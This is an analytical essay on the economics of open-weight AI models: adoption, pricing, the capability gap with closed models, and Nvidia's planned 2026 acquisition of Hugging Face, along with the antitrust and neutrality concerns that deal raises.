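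Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla blames on the tools for running them. The difficulty developers named most often, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which remains even when a model's weights are free. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

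Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025), that closed models still had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Longpre and colleagues also write that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. If prices differ by the same factor, 80 units of closed use at a price of 6 bring in 480 and 20 units of open use at a price of 1 bring in 20. Closed providers would then collect 96% of revenue, which is close to the estimate.

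In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July, about a thousand times Hugging Face's recurring revenue at the time. Revenue is a poor measure of how much people use open models, since a company that runs a free model on its own server pays the developer nothing. But revenue funds research and the next training run, where the closed providers have an enormous advantage.

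### Prices and the capability lag

Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's fall report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the price of a million output tokens as $4.40 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page from a single request. The saving is smaller for customers who want the best open model. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a general index of ability.

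On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Because the weights are public, other hosts can still charge less if their costs are low enough. If none can, DeepSeek was probably selling below cost, and its customers depended on its willingness to keep doing so.

The best open models have stayed a few months behind the best closed ones. The fall report puts the delay at two to five months, and Epoch AI's average is about four. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The best closed models managed tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, and a factor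 of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the delay is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

Open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months:

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7

This would put them level in the summer of 2027, roughly when Delangue expects Chinese labs to lead. The projection is fragile because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and finds that the gap reopens with each round of releases. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the index were all closed models from the labs that Delangue says work in silos, and the next four were open.

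A few months' delay matters more for some work than others. On a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. By the usual formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A law firm searching thousands of pages might reasonably pay the higher price, but a shop that wants a simple web page has little reason to.

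### Whether power has spread

One sign that open models have spread power is how quickly their leaders have changed. Meta's Llama was the base for 44% of new adapted models in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% to zero in a year. A company with lasting market power would not lose its customers that fast. There are also more suppliers. Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and several Chinese labs now compete at low prices.

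Users have also gained control. Alibaba cannot withdraw the copies of Qwen that people already have, or charge more for them. A government can adapt a copy to its own language and run it on domestic computers, which Hugging Face presents as a form of national independence. Having 46% of downloads therefore gives Alibaba much less power than 46% of sales would give a closed provider.

But Alibaba has more influence over what people build next. By February 2026, 69% of new adapted models started from its Qwen models. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 also derived from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of those were only compressed or converted copies, which makes the dependence look greater than it is, but some are serious products. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that the coding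 company Cursor built its Composer model on a large Chinese one. If Alibaba or DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, their users would keep the old models but would need someone else to pay for new ones.

Those users could not easily remake the models. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the data and code, everyone else inherits the original developer's decisions by default. The decline also weakens Delangue's 2023 argument to Congress that openness would let outsiders study how a model was made.

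According to Begeek, Delangue sees Americans' heavy use of Chinese models as a problem to correct, but not as a reason to distrust open models in general. On the evidence so far, openness has weakened each developer's hold over its existing customers. It has done less to increase the number of developers that can make a leading model, and the new ones are mostly large or well-funded Chinese companies. In the United States, Nvidia and AMD published the most new models in 2026, with more than 200 each. Many of those models are versions tuned to the publisher's own chips, so their wider use helps sell those chips.

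## Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Delangue presented the sale as a way to spread power in AI, although Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, would then own the main website for sharing open models.

### From a refused investment to a sale

Nvidia first invested in Hugging Face in 2023, in a funding round that valued the company at $4.5 billion. In 2025, Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*). That money would have bought roughly 7% of the company. Delangue has not confirmed the offer. He told reporters that past coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging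 Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*).

Delangue said he approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the summer of 2026. He recalled telling Huang, "We want to make open source AI big" (CNBC interview transcript, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue*, 2026). Huang said he would have preferred Hugging Face to stay independent, but that other companies were bidding and Nvidia had to offer $12.9 billion to win. Neither man named the other bidders.

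Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and give employees who stay up to $1 billion in equity. All three founders plan to join Nvidia, and the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it. The payment to shareholders is about 80 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which Nolan put at roughly $150 million. Nvidia sells that much in about four hours, so it is clearly buying Hugging Face for its site, which 18 million people and 200,000 companies use, rather than for its current sales.

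Delangue told CNBC that closed providers' APIs could come to dominate, with everyone outsourcing their AI to them, or that AI could become something anyone can own and build. He thought open-source AI needed more money and visibility to bring about the second future, and he wanted the Hub to reach 100 million builders within a few years. He said the July intrusion had also shown the company how much it needed open models. He told reporters on a call that an open-model hub is "structurally, by definition, a de-concentration platform", according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026).

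Hugging Face plausibly needed money, since it runs the Hub on a small company's revenue. But it had said it was nearing profitability, which suggests it wanted the money to grow faster rather than to survive. Delangue's word "de-concentration" describes the market for models, and he did not explain how the sale would reduce concentration in chips.

### What Nvidia promised

Huang made these commitments when he announced the deal:

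- Hugging Face will remain open to the whole AI industry and support open-source and open-weight models from every model builder.
- Developers will choose their own models, software frameworks, clouds and hosting services.
- Hugging Face will keep supporting work on several clouds and on different companies' AI chips.
- Developers will not have to use Nvidia's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it.

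Nvidia put some of these promises in a Form 8-K, the report that a listed American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. The filing covers openness, users' freedom to upload and download what they choose, and support for other chipmakers, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). The filing leaves out Huang's promise on X and Nvidia's blog that developers will not have to use Nvidia's computing.

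Neither kind of promise gives outsiders much protection. Investors may have a legal claim if a filing misleads them, but a developer or a rival such as AMD could not use this filing to make Hugging Face support a particular chip. Huang's position also proved less secure than it looked in September. Huang, who had made the fourth promise, resigned on 11 November and held no post at the company until the board reinstated him on 23 November. A regulator could make the promises enforceable conditions of the sale, but none has done so yet.

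The wording would also let Nvidia make its own chips the default, the cheapest and the best documented option, as long as it didn't require anyone to use them. In December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the plan was for the platform not to favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. That would be a stronger commitment than any of Huang's four.

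### How Nvidia could use the Hub against rivals

A developer who wants an open model usually finds it on the Hub, loads it with Hugging Face's software and chooses a machine to run it on. After the sale, Nvidia would control the Hub and the software and sell most of the chips.

Much of the concern is about Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for loading and running models. Eric Hartford, who created an open model called Dolphin, told Forlini that the library is "the gatekeeper for model releases". He thought Hugging Face already leaned towards Nvidia, but only because so many people use Nvidia's chips. As the owner, Nvidia would have a reason to favour its own chips deliberately. It could make sure each new model ran well on them on the day of release, and let support for AMD's or Google's chips arrive weeks later.

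Such delays would raise rivals' costs. Suppose a server with eight Nvidia processors rents for $24 an hour and a rival's equivalent for $20. Over a month of continuous use, the rival's server saves a customer $2,920. If the customer must spend $3,000 on an engineer's time to get new models working on it, the saving is gone. The rival then has to cut its price further or do the engineering itself, while Nvidia can keep its price unchanged.

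Nvidia could also use the Hub's search results and recommendations to promote its own models, of which it has published more than 500. It could learn from the Hub's usage data as well. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Nvidia would see which models, datasets and designs were gaining popularity weeks before the technology press did, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The Hub already publishes download counts, so the advantage would come from more detailed records. For example, if Nvidia could see which companies were downloading models adapted for AMD's chips, its sales staff would know which companies to offer a discount.

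### Nvidia's reasons to keep the Hub open

Nvidia also has a strong interest in the spread of open models. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Axios he estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of them are developing their own chips. If thousands of other companies run open models on their own or rented machines, Nvidia has more customers and depends less on those seven. Ellerbroek added that more competition among models and clouds would lower the prices of both and leave more of the industry's profit to chipmakers.

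Huang told CNBC that cloud companies account for half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. In the same interview, he recommended that people use closed models as much as they can. Nvidia earns money from both, so it does not need open models to beat closed ones as long as AI use keeps growing.

This gives Nvidia good reason to welcome models from every developer, including Chinese ones, but much less reason to treat every chip equally, because an open model running on an AMD processor earns Nvidia nothing. Nvidia's main restraint would be the fear of driving away developers and losing the demand it paid for. The specialist news service MLex, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, likewise expected hardware neutrality to become the central issue in the merger reviews.

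### Whether unhappy users could fork it

Reporters asked on the call whether Nvidia might gradually neglect rival hardware. "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it," Delangue replied. A fork is a copy of open-source code that other people develop independently. Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who wrote SiliconANGLE's article, considered the threat of a fork stronger than any promise, because Nvidia had paid for developers' trust and would lose it by favouring its own products.

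Anyone can download a model's weights and, if the licence allows, offer them elsewhere. Developers can fork Transformers and Hugging Face's other libraries. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, pointed out that people can run the weights with open programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which already work on competing chips. Neither program belongs to Hugging Face, so a company that uses them depends less on Transformers.

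Users can also easily change the download address. According to *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian technology company noze, Hugging Face's software contacts huggingface.co unless the user sets another address in HF_ENDPOINT. A company can use that setting to download from its own server or from a mirror, a site that keeps copies of the same files.

But most people never change the default download address. Every tutorial and program that names a model without an address sends its users to the Hub, and anyone running a fork would have to persuade each of them to look elsewhere. The instructions for running a model are also on its page, separate from the weights. noze cites GLM-5.3, whose page explains how to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Volunteers also make compressed versions, which are in separate repositories under other names. Someone careful could mirror all of this on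 a given day, but they would need the same volunteers to keep the copies up to date.

Storing a mirror of the Hub would be easier than the Hub's size suggests. Because 1.5% of repositories receive almost all downloads, a mirror could meet nearly all the demand with about 45,000 of them. At an illustrative 50 gigabytes each, they would fill 2,250 terabytes, which would cost about $45,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Sending the files to users would cost more. A billion downloads of one gigabyte each, at one cent per gigabyte, would cost $10 million. A large company or a group of universities could pay that, but volunteers probably could not. ModelScope already distributes many of the same models, so anyone leaving the Hub would have an existing alternative for those.

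The threat of a fork therefore works better against a sudden, obvious change, such as a ban on models for AMD chips, than against support for rivals that gets slightly worse each month. A developer who leaves the Hub before others do gives up its audience and gains little, so each has a reason to wait.

### The regulators and the Arm precedent

Reuters reported on 28 October 2026 that the US Justice Department had been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, and the department declined to comment.

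These questions accompany a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology it licensed. They are also reviewing Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep access open there too, so its treatment of SchedMD's users is an early test of how well it keeps such promises. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

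As of 29 October, the US Justice Department had not publicly issued a "second request", according to 方 (2026) in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. A second request is a formal demand for information that delays a merger while officials study it. On 4 December the deal still awaited regulatory clearance, and Delangue said leadership changes at Nvidia had not derailed it.

European and British authorities do not appear to have opened a formal review by then. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, expected close attention in Paris, where half of Hugging Face's staff work, and in Brussels. The European Commission may need a national authority to bring it the case. Its usual thresholds require at least two of the companies to each have EU sales above €100 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are only about €130 million. Nvidia's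 purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips efficiently, also fell below the thresholds. Italy called that deal in for review, and the Commission then approved it without conditions (EU Reporter, *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*).

Regulators have stopped an Nvidia acquisition before. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry. Arm's customers feared it would favour Nvidia, according to TechCentral's *Nvidia deal threatens ARM’s status as the Switzerland of chips* (2020). Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later.

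Hugging Face resembles Arm in that both served competitors on equal terms, and Nvidia was one of those competitors. But a chipmaker whose products used Arm's designs could not easily replace them, whereas AMD can build and sell a processor without Hugging Face. Regulators would have to show that losing equal treatment on the Hub would seriously harm a rival, which is harder to prove than harm from losing a chip design. They might settle for conditions that guarantee equal access.

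### What the sale does to the argument

Hugging Face argues that open weights free customers from depending on a model's developer. This argument still holds because the sale does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

But the company had also offered itself as shared infrastructure that no competitor controlled. Its investors in 2023 included Google, Nvidia and Salesforce, and none of them owned it. In *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, a Hub user called NitrAI wrote that the site's whole appeal had been as a neutral place to use any chip. If the founders refused a 7% investment in 2025 to protect their independence, that reason applies far more strongly to selling the whole company. Delangue says he will run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, but Nvidia will be able to replace him.

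Delangue has warned for years about power being held by a few companies, and he is now selling the Hub to the most valuable company in the world. His best defence is that the alternatives may have been worse. Unlike Nvidia, a closed provider that bought the Hub would have had a reason to hold open models back. But the sale also fits an objection Widder, Whittaker and West had been making since 2023, that large firms can profit from openness by owning what surrounds the models.

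### Signs to watch

SiliconANGLE, noze and Inside the Suits suggest ways to check whether Nvidia keeps its promises. The table lists their suggestions and others that follow from the concerns above.

| What to watch | Neutrality kept | Neutrality lost |
|---|---|---|
| New models in Transformers | Support for rival chips arrives as quickly as before the sale | The delay for rival chips grows |
| Model pages | Developers can give instructions for any chip, with equal prominence | Nvidia's options come first or others disappear |
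| Mirrors | HF_ENDPOINT and the Hub's API keep working with them | Changes to the software break them |
| Search and recommendations | Nvidia's models follow the same ranking rules as everyone else's | Nvidia's models rise on the Hub but not on other platforms |
| Usage data | A published rule keeps customers' records from Nvidia's chip and sales teams | Those teams can see the records |
| Hub policy | Hugging Face's own team decides | Nvidia's executives overrule it |

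Outsiders can check the first four themselves but would need an auditor or a regulator for the last two. They would also need measurements from before the sale closes. Hugging Face's software already works best with the most popular chips, so a gap between Nvidia and its rivals in 2028 would prove little unless someone had recorded its size in 2026.
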